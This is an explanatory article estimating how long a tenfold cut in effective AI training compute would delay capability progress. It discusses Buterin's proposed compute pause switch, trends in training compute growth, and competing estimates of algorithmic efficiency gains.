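# Converting a tenfold cut in effective training compute into years of AI delay

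## What is being converted, and by what arithmetic?

Developers of leading AI models have made them more capable partly by using more computing power for training and partly by finding methods that get more out of each unit of it. Computing power comes from physical chips, mostly in large data centres, which makes it an obvious target for anyone who wants to slow AI progress. If the computing power available for training fell to a tenth, how much later would a given level of capability arrive? People usually estimate the delay by dividing the size of the cut by the yearly rate of growth, with both measured in factors of ten. At commonly used rates, the delay is a little under a year.

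A proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the question practical. In *d/acc* (January 2025), he took up an objection to his earlier writing on defensive technologies, which was that if very powerful AI is only a few years off, building defences will not be enough and somebody must also slow the dangerous work down. His first choice for doing this was legal liability, but in case that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He argued that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

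Under Buterin's scheme, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not refer to any particular machine, so the bodies would have to authorise every machine or none and could not secretly exempt a military. Buterin thought that the mere existence of the switch would do developers little harm, and that cutting computing power by 90 to 99 percent, rather than entirely, would avoid the need for kill switches in laptops. He called the idea a temporary stopgap, since he reckoned that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (Basu, 2026) reports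 that in early 2026 he still defended a cut of 90 to 99 percent as better than the complete halt to AI data centres that Senator Sanders wanted.

Buterin treats the length of the cut, one to two years, as the time humanity would gain. The delay in AI capability may differ and has to be calculated separately, because methods keep improving while the chips are off, and the chips come back on afterwards.

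### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train its language model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵, roughly 10,000 times as much, to train GPT-4, which came out four years later.

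A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about four OOMs. A tripling is 0.48 OOM, and a fivefold rise is 0.70. The unit is convenient because growth rates that multiply in ordinary numbers add in OOMs. A 90 percent cut removes one OOM, and a 99 percent cut removes two.

Training compute includes the operations used in pretraining and in later stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Later stages increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a programming exercise graded by a test, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

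The other component of effective compute is efficiency. An essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measures progress in training methods by the compute they save. With better algorithms or data, a developer needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took the same amount of compute to train. On a chart of capability against training compute, such an improvement moves the curve to the left.

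Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, measured relative to the methods of a fixed year. If the methods of 2026 need a third of the compute that the methods of 2025 needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to 2025, because a developer using the older methods would have needed that much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this to the two GPT models. Efficiency tripled each year for four years, which multiplies the 10,000-fold rise in physical compute by about 80 and brings the total rise in effective compute to nearly six OOMs.

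Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, extends the idea to reinforcement learning in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He counts a model as a factor of ten ahead of its predecessor if matching it with the predecessor's process would take ten times as much reinforcement learning.

Distillation, a common technique, fits the definition badly. Developers train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model becomes nearly as capable with very little compute of its own. Epoch AI points out that this apparently large gain in efficiency comes from a larger model that somebody has already trained, so it does not let a developer who has only ever trained models of a certain size reach higher capabilities at that size.

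### The division

Let C be the training compute of the largest run that a developer can carry out at time t, and A the efficiency of the methods at that time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write capability as

Y = F(A × C),

where F is a function about which they assume only that it is smooth enough to differentiate. Their Y is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time, but any measure of capability could take its place. Differentiating shows that the growth rate of Y is the growth rate of C plus the growth rate of A, all multiplied by a term for how strongly capability responds to compute. So the two growth rates add. If physical compute grows by c OOMs a year and efficiency by a OOMs a year, effective compute E follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

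log₁₀ E(t) = log₁₀ E(0) + (c + a) × t

Now cut C to a tenth at time zero, once, and let both quantities go on growing as before. The line drops by exactly one OOM and keeps its slope:

log₁₀ E(t) = log₁₀ E(0) − 1 + (c + a) × t

The lower line reaches any given height later than the upper one, by the time that growth needs to make up the missing OOM:

lag = 1 / (c + a) years

For a cut by a factor of k, the numerator is log₁₀ k. The result does not depend on the function F. As long as more effective compute means more capability, equal effective compute means equal capability, so one can calculate the lag without knowing how much capability a tenfold increase in effective compute adds.

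If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 OOMs a year. A tenfold cut removes one OOM, so it causes a delay of 1/1.18 = 0.85 years, about ten months. A 99 percent cut removes two OOMs and doubles the delay to 1.7 years. Buterin's range would correspond to a delay of ten to twenty months if the cut were a single permanent step down and growth continued from there.

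Greenblatt also estimates that effective compute grows around 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs, and he uses this rate to convert a gain in compute, rather than a cut, into years. He expects effective compute to grow by about six OOMs in the first year after AI systems take over AI research completely, which he equates to about five years of progress at the ordinary pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a growth rate of more than 10-fold a year from pretraining. At exactly 10-fold a year, a tenfold cut would cause a delay of exactly one year.

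A cut of this sort reduces the size of the next training run but leaves existing models intact. Their owners still have the weights, the numbers that training produces, and can go on using them. The table follows the worked case, with effective compute set to 100 just before the cut.

| Months after the cut | Largest run, had there been no cut | Largest new run after the cut | Best model in existence after the cut |
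|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 387 | 39 | 100 |
| 10.2 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 1,500 | 150 | 150 |
| 24 | 22,500 | 2,250 | 2,250 |

For ten months, any model that a developer trains from scratch is weaker than one that already exists, and the frontier does not advance. The run that then matches the old frontier uses only about 39 percent of the physical compute of the last run before the cut, because ten months of better methods supply the remaining factor of 2.5. From then on the frontier advances at its former speed, but it stays a factor of ten in effective compute, or ten months, behind where it would have been without the cut.

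### What "a tenfold cut" can mean

People use "a tenfold cut in effective training compute" for quite different events. The narrowest, and the one the formula describes best, is a limit on final training runs. A law or treaty might cap these at a tenth of their former size without restricting the chips developers use to run experiments and serve customers. This would reduce C without directly slowing A.

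Buterin's switch would reach well beyond final runs, because a chip without its weekly signatures stops, whatever it was computing. An illustrative company budget in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an idea of how much else would stop. Research on capabilities, which includes experiments, data generation and the training of better models, takes 64 percent of the compute. Serving customers takes another 19 percent, and most of the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle machines.

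A company with that budget that lost nine tenths of its chips could cut some activities by less than tenfold and others by more. If it stopped serving customers and gave all its remaining compute to capabilities research, that research would go from 64 units of compute to 10, a fall of 6.4 times. This is an extreme case, since the company would have no revenue. The company could protect its final runs further by cutting experiments, or let each run take more months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a milder case, in which a laboratory's total stock of compute grows more slowly but the laboratory may be able to keep its training runs growing 5 times a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share. A tenfold cut in chips can therefore mean a less than tenfold cut in training compute. But it can also take chips away from the experiments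 that produce better methods, which a limit on final runs would not do.

Effective compute itself can also fall tenfold, through any combination of losses that multiplies to ten, such as a fivefold cut in physical compute and a halving of efficiency. The lag is then 1/(c + a), almost by definition. But regulators can't act on effective compute directly. A policy removes chips or limits training runs, and someone then has to work out how far effective compute falls.

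### What the formula takes for granted

The ten-month figure holds only under a number of assumptions:

- Compute and efficiency both go on growing at the rates put into the formula. For efficiency the choice of rate is wide open: *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. With compute growing 5 times a year, that spread alone moves the lag from ten months down to about five.
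- After the cut, compute starts growing again at once from its lower level. If regulators instead held it flat, the lag would have no fixed length and would grow for as long as they did so.
- Better methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the condition formally: algorithmic progress must be "scale-free", so that it enters capability only through the product A × C. On Epoch AI's chart, this means that the curves before and after an improvement are parallel.
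- Capability rises steadily with effective compute, without long plateaus or sudden jumps. The formula gives a lag in any case, but on a plateau the lag would make no difference to what models can do.
- Researchers go on finding better methods at full speed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a reason for doubt, which is that they must run experiments to develop and validate new algorithms, so a restriction on compute may slow this work too.
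- Developers train each new model from scratch, and it is ready as soon as the compute for it exists. Whitfill and colleagues make a similar simplification about timing and acknowledge that in reality some delay must lie between obtaining compute and having deployed models.
- Nobody catches up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple pictures of a laboratory that stops making its training runs bigger for a while. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, and a pause of a given length costs exactly that length. In the other, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and the laboratory jumps back up to it when the pause ends. The formula belongs with the first picture. The post places the truth somewhere in the middle, at a point its author does not know, and for a cut that ends after a year or two, that point determines how much of the delay is left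 once the chips are back.

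## How fast does the training compute of leading models grow?

In the formula, c is the yearly growth of training compute. In the worked case, it is fivefold, or 0.70 OOM, a rate that comes from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. Leading developers seldom publish how many operations a model took to train, so many entries in the database are outside estimates.

### Estimating compute that a developer has not disclosed

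If the developer has published the size of the model and of its training data, those two numbers are enough to estimate the training compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³, operations (FLOP).

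Otherwise, one can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision then usual for training, so at full speed the run would have used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A utilisation of one third gives the usual estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a guess of one half would give a figure 50 percent higher.

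For some models, outsiders know neither the training data nor the hardware. Epoch AI identified which of these might have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by looking for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed that threshold. This method is rougher, because a developer with unusually efficient methods will seem to have used more compute than it did.

Errors of this kind matter little to a trend over many years. A factor-of-two error in an estimate is 0.3 OOM, while training compute has risen by about four OOMs since 2020. The same error matters more over two years, since it shifts the estimated growth rate by 0.15 OOM a year, about a fifth of the trend of fivefold annual growth. Estimates differ widely even for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run, while Transformer mentions a doubtful claim of 10²⁷ and other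 estimates closer to 10²⁶.

### The measured trend

Epoch AI's longest series covers "notable" models, which are heavily cited, set a benchmark record, have historical importance or are widely used. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute against release date. From 2010 to May 2024, compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models released since February 2022, the estimate is 4.4, but the interval is 1.5 to 11.8, so two years of releases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Epoch AI also tried lines with a bend or a jump, and a curve that steepens over time. None fitted the notable models reliably better than the straight line, though Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

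The rate depends on which models one counts and from when:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 | 0.61 |
| All notable models | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 | 0.64 |
| Ten largest at the time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 | 0.72 |
| Ten largest, after a slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 | 0.62 |
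| The same, with two AlphaGo systems included | about 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 | 0.52 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 | 0.98 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 | 0.70 |
| Five largest language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5× | 4–6 | 0.70 |

The highest rate, 9.5 times, mostly reflects language models catching up with the rest of the field. They began small and grew quickly until, around 2020, they were as large as any other models. The lowest rate comes from including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that learned the board game Go by reinforcement learning and used most of their compute on simulated games. They used so much compute for their time that growth after them looks slow. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit as atypical, but that choice is harder to defend now that language models also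 learn from their own attempts at problems.

Extending such a line from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have predicted a largest model of 10²⁵ FLOP at fourfold growth a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ at fivefold. The actual figure, about 2 × 10²⁵, lies in between. But a forecaster in June 2020 did not have those rates. The data then showed growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the largest ones, which would have put GPT-4 anywhere from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

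The last row is the current figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. It probably relies heavily on older models, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the growth rate has not changed since 2020. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, which is when the largest runs stopped growing as expected.

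### Why the largest runs stalled around 2025

If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) adds that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which implies growth of at most 1.6 times (0.19 OOM) a year. Some developers trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Over that period, the annual growth factor for the largest models was therefore more than three times that for the best models.

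One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible", since it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. By one estimate, serving users alone took 44 percent. Most companies also had no single site big enough for the run, and spreading it over several data centres would have made it less efficient.

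The other reason was that extra compute improved models more when used outside pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, then arrived along with techniques that made much more reinforcement learning worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates, roughly and from limited data, that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training gets the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

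OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but that would have taken more experiments, more practice problems and more time, because a large model is slower to run through them. Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power still grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the 2025 total was split about evenly between research and training and serving users.

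The shift to reinforcement learning could hold down total training compute only briefly. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and later training takes one. If later training grows a hundredfold, the total only doubles, from 101 to 200, but after that, tripling both parts triples the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing this later training tenfold every four months, a pace it expected to last not much more than a year. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. Counting only pretraining would therefore capture not much more than half of Grok 4's total.

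Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises the same problem as distillation. Epoch AI leaves open whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. When a developer trains one large model and then several small ones on its output, the developer's training compute will appear to fall if the small models' totals exclude the large model's compute, and to rise if they include it.

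### What the new data centres changed

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million.

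Such sites remove the obstacle that OpenAI faced in early 2025. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size a month. At that rate, a single site could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than two and a half months. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach over 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

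The commentary page *GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying in March 2026 that, at its first site in Abilene, Texas, the company was training what he thought would be the world's best model. Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents that month, some 30 times the computing capacity used to train GPT-4. If OpenAI used all of it for as long as it had trained GPT-4, and at the same utilisation, the run used about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be slightly more than Grok 4's training compute and well below the fivefold trend.

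gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post under a pseudonym, offers an account of what followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and made use of an overhang, the chips that had piled up in the meantime, in a few progressively larger runs. The post presents this as the explanation to beat for the drop in pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured from early 2026 on. It is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits what Epoch AI had expected in 2025, namely that runs would return to trend because companies had gone on building data centres throughout the stall.

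### Spending, better chips and longer runs

Training compute can grow because developers spend more, because a dollar buys more computing, or because each run lasts longer. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplies growth in spending of 2.6 times a year by growth in operations per dollar of 1.35 times and gets 3.5 times. It leaves out longer runs, which it does not expect to continue. Epoch AI finds, from 38 large language models released since 2020, that runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year. Putting that back gives 4.9 times, close to the measured trend. In OOMs the sum is 0.41 + 0.13 + 0.15 = 0.69, with spending supplying 60 percent of the growth. (Epoch AI's own figure for the growth of training costs, 3.5 times a year, is higher than 2.6, perhaps because a longer run also costs more.)

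Training runs will stop getting longer before the other sources of compute growth end. A developer who wants a model by a certain date must choose chips and methods when the run starts, so each extra month of training means starting with older ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With efficiency tripling each year and chips improving 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. If the past trend continued, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

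The faster methods improve, the tighter the limit on the length of a training run. If they improve tenfold a year, the best length falls to 4.6 months. Redwood Research argues on similar grounds that runs may even get shorter. GPT-4 took about three months to train, and gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs in 2026, so OpenAI's training runs may already have stopped getting longer.

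Better chips should keep contributing to the growth of training compute until 2030, whatever happens to budgets. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then about doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The longer-run rate of 1.35-fold a year is safer for planning, and alone it adds only 0.13 orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute a year.

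Most of the growth comes from spending, whose limits are also the most disputed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chip sales are growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total stock of chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth of the stock must eventually slow to the same rate.

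For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. They had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

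The case for growth in training compute slowing before 2030 seems stronger than the case for it continuing at its current pace, at least without a large economic boom. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Redwood Research expects compute growth to slow by around 2029 because of a shortage of either investment or chip factories. The largest site now planned, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which implies growth of about 2.2 times a year from Colossus 2 in November 2026, though companies may announce larger sites or train across several at once. Epoch AI's dashboard, however, describes current trends as set to continue through 2030.

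### A range for c

A reasonable low value for c is 0.4 OOM a year, or 2.5-fold growth. Chip sales are currently growing at this rate, and compute would too if the large cloud companies kept raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year while chips improved 1.49-fold a year. This value would apply once the leading developers could no longer increase their share of chips. If spending stopped growing, c would eventually fall below this, though the stock of chips would keep growing for some years.

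The central value is 0.6, or fourfold growth a year. OpenAI's computing power grew at that pace in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thought it would probably do so again in 2026. The value is a little below the fivefold yearly trend in training compute because that trend came partly from training runs getting longer, which probably won't continue for long.

A high value is 0.8 OOM a year, or just over sixfold growth, which is about the top of Epoch AI's interval for the trend since 2020. Anthropic's compute would grow almost this fast if its spending kept quadrupling and chips kept improving at their recent rate. Developers catching up after the stall could also grow their compute this fast for a year or two.

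With efficiency tripling each year, a tenfold cut causes a lag of about 14 months at the low value of c, 11 months at the central value and nine months at the high value.

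## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The second rate in the formula, a, is the yearly growth in efficiency. The worked case used threefold a year (0.48 OOM), which is roughly what researchers found for language models published up to 2023. Newer estimates mostly range from about threefold to twentyfold a year. Efficiency is harder to measure than training compute because nobody can observe it directly. A new model usually has both better methods and more compute than an old one, so researchers have to work out how much each contributed.

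### Following one level of capability

The more intuitive method is to choose a level of capability and track the least compute that reaches it:

1. Choose a narrow band of scores on a benchmark, or on an index built from several.
2. Find the first model that scored in the band, and note its release date and training compute.
3. Among later models in the band, keep each one that used less compute than every model before it.
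4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line. The slope is the yearly fall in OOM.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Among major developers, the first model in their data to score 15 percent (after a correction for guessing) was Google's Flan-UL2, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fiftyfold fall. The data cover two and a half years, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 4.8 a year. If one includes small developers, a single model that took unusually little compute to train makes the fall close to 8,000-fold, or a factor of at least 36 a year.

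In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which Epoch AI bases its Epoch Capabilities Index. They applied the fixed-level method to ten overlapping bands of this score. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They considered the method quite unreliable.

An analysis from December 2025 combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, to measure how fast the compute needed to reach each of a series of scores fell between March 2023 and September 2025. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60, the top of the range that *The Closing Window* cites. At one score the rate was 30,000 times a year, because xAI's Grok 3, a very large run, reached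 it first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Epoch AI, which surveyed the estimates in a 2026 newsletter, also reports the analyst's overall guess of 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The other method uses models of every capability level at once. It starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts unseen text) from its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

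L = L₀ + u / N^α + v / D^β

Here L₀ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and u, v, α and β are constants. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, added time by replacing N and D with effective quantities that grow as methods improve:

N_eff = N × exp(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the date of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the rates at which developers learn to get more out of each weight and each token. If α′ were 0.69, a model with one billion weights published two years after the reference year would perform like a model with four billion weights from the reference year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. If N and D stay fixed, effective compute grows at the rate α′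 + β′, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years.

The authors collected test results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. They tried about 90 variants of the equation and checked how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, or 0.45 OOM. The threefold rate that people still quote comes from this result.

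The first version of the paper gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, meaning that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In the final version, Ho and colleagues widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range close to the narrower one, a factor of 2 to 6 a year.

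The result is mostly of historical interest for the conversion, because it covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The authors were also cautious about extrapolating their rate over long periods. It implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, put overall progress at 4.5 times a year. He started from the threefold rate and argued that loss misses much of what developers had been improving. Reinforcement learning and better data selection can improve a model's programming without making it much better at predicting text. He reached his figure by judgement, "eyeballing" recent gains against those from extra compute, and was sympathetic to substantially higher figures.

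The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is about 6 times a year. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. They first estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share their methods and data and differ in compute, so compute should explain the differences in capability. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have needed exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as much of it. When they instead estimated everything in one regression over all models, they got 20 times a year.

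Mertens and colleagues ran a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5 times per year. The regression shows no further gain after the middle period, which ended in June 2024. But it excludes reasoning models, and according to Ho, Denain and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

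Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. Its author, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 and 2025 papers, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He is fairly confident only that the rate is severalfold a year, because different methods and individual cases all support that. For example, comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives 2 to 5 times a year. His guess is higher than most of the fitted estimates partly because it covers all training, while they capture little of the gains made after pretraining. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some mathematics and science benchmarks.

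The table adds an estimate of 3.5 times a year that Whitfill and colleagues derived from time horizons.

| Estimate | Design | Times per year | Interval or range | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time term, pretraining loss | 2.8 | 1.5–64 | 0.45 |
| Redwood Research, May 2025 | Judgement | 4.5 | none given | 0.65 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | Growth of time horizons minus growth of compute | 3.5 | 1.9–37 | 0.55 |
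| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Two-step fit | 6 | 1–50 | 0.77 |
| The same | Single regression | 20 | 7–40 | 1.30 |
| The same | Fixed capability, median | 10 | 2–400 | 1.00 |
| Analysis with Artificial Analysis scores, December 2025 | Fixed capability, median | 16 | 2–200 (around a guess of 20) | 1.20 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Regression with developer effects, shared progress only | 3.5 | none given | 0.54 |
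| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement after a survey | 10 | 2–50 | 1.00 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from small samples. The two-step fit estimates k from only 12 Llama models, four in each of three families. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4 times a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute raised capability less in Llama 3.1, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the higher figure.

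Every method also relies on figures for each model's training compute, which for leading models are often outsiders' estimates. Comparisons over short periods can then give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. The fixed-level method is especially sensitive to errors in compute because it keeps only the model that used the least compute at each date, so underestimates are more likely than overestimates to affect the trend.

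Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared scores on benchmarks that leading companies had publicized with scores on those they hadn't. Models did better on the publicized ones by 0.12 points on the capability scale, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress at the usual pace or, with k at 0.168, a doubling of compute. The difference could easily have been chance. Targeting benchmarks would raise the yearly rate only to the extent that it increased each year, so it probably explains little of the gap between 3 and 20.

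Distillation can have a much larger effect. The newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with 3 percent of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency if one ignores the larger model's compute. Yet excluding distilled models hardly changed the two-step estimate, which was 6 times a year without them and 5 times a year with them. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so the sample without distilled models probably still included some.

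Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the 2024 paper's equations give every developer the same efficiency at any one date, although some clearly have better methods than others. This biases the estimate, rather than only adding noise, because developers take their methods into account when choosing the size of their models. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the regression will attribute to data some of the improvement that came from methods, and so underestimate efficiency progress. The bias could also go the other way, because a company with much better methods may be able to release the leading model with a modest amount of data and have no reason to use more.

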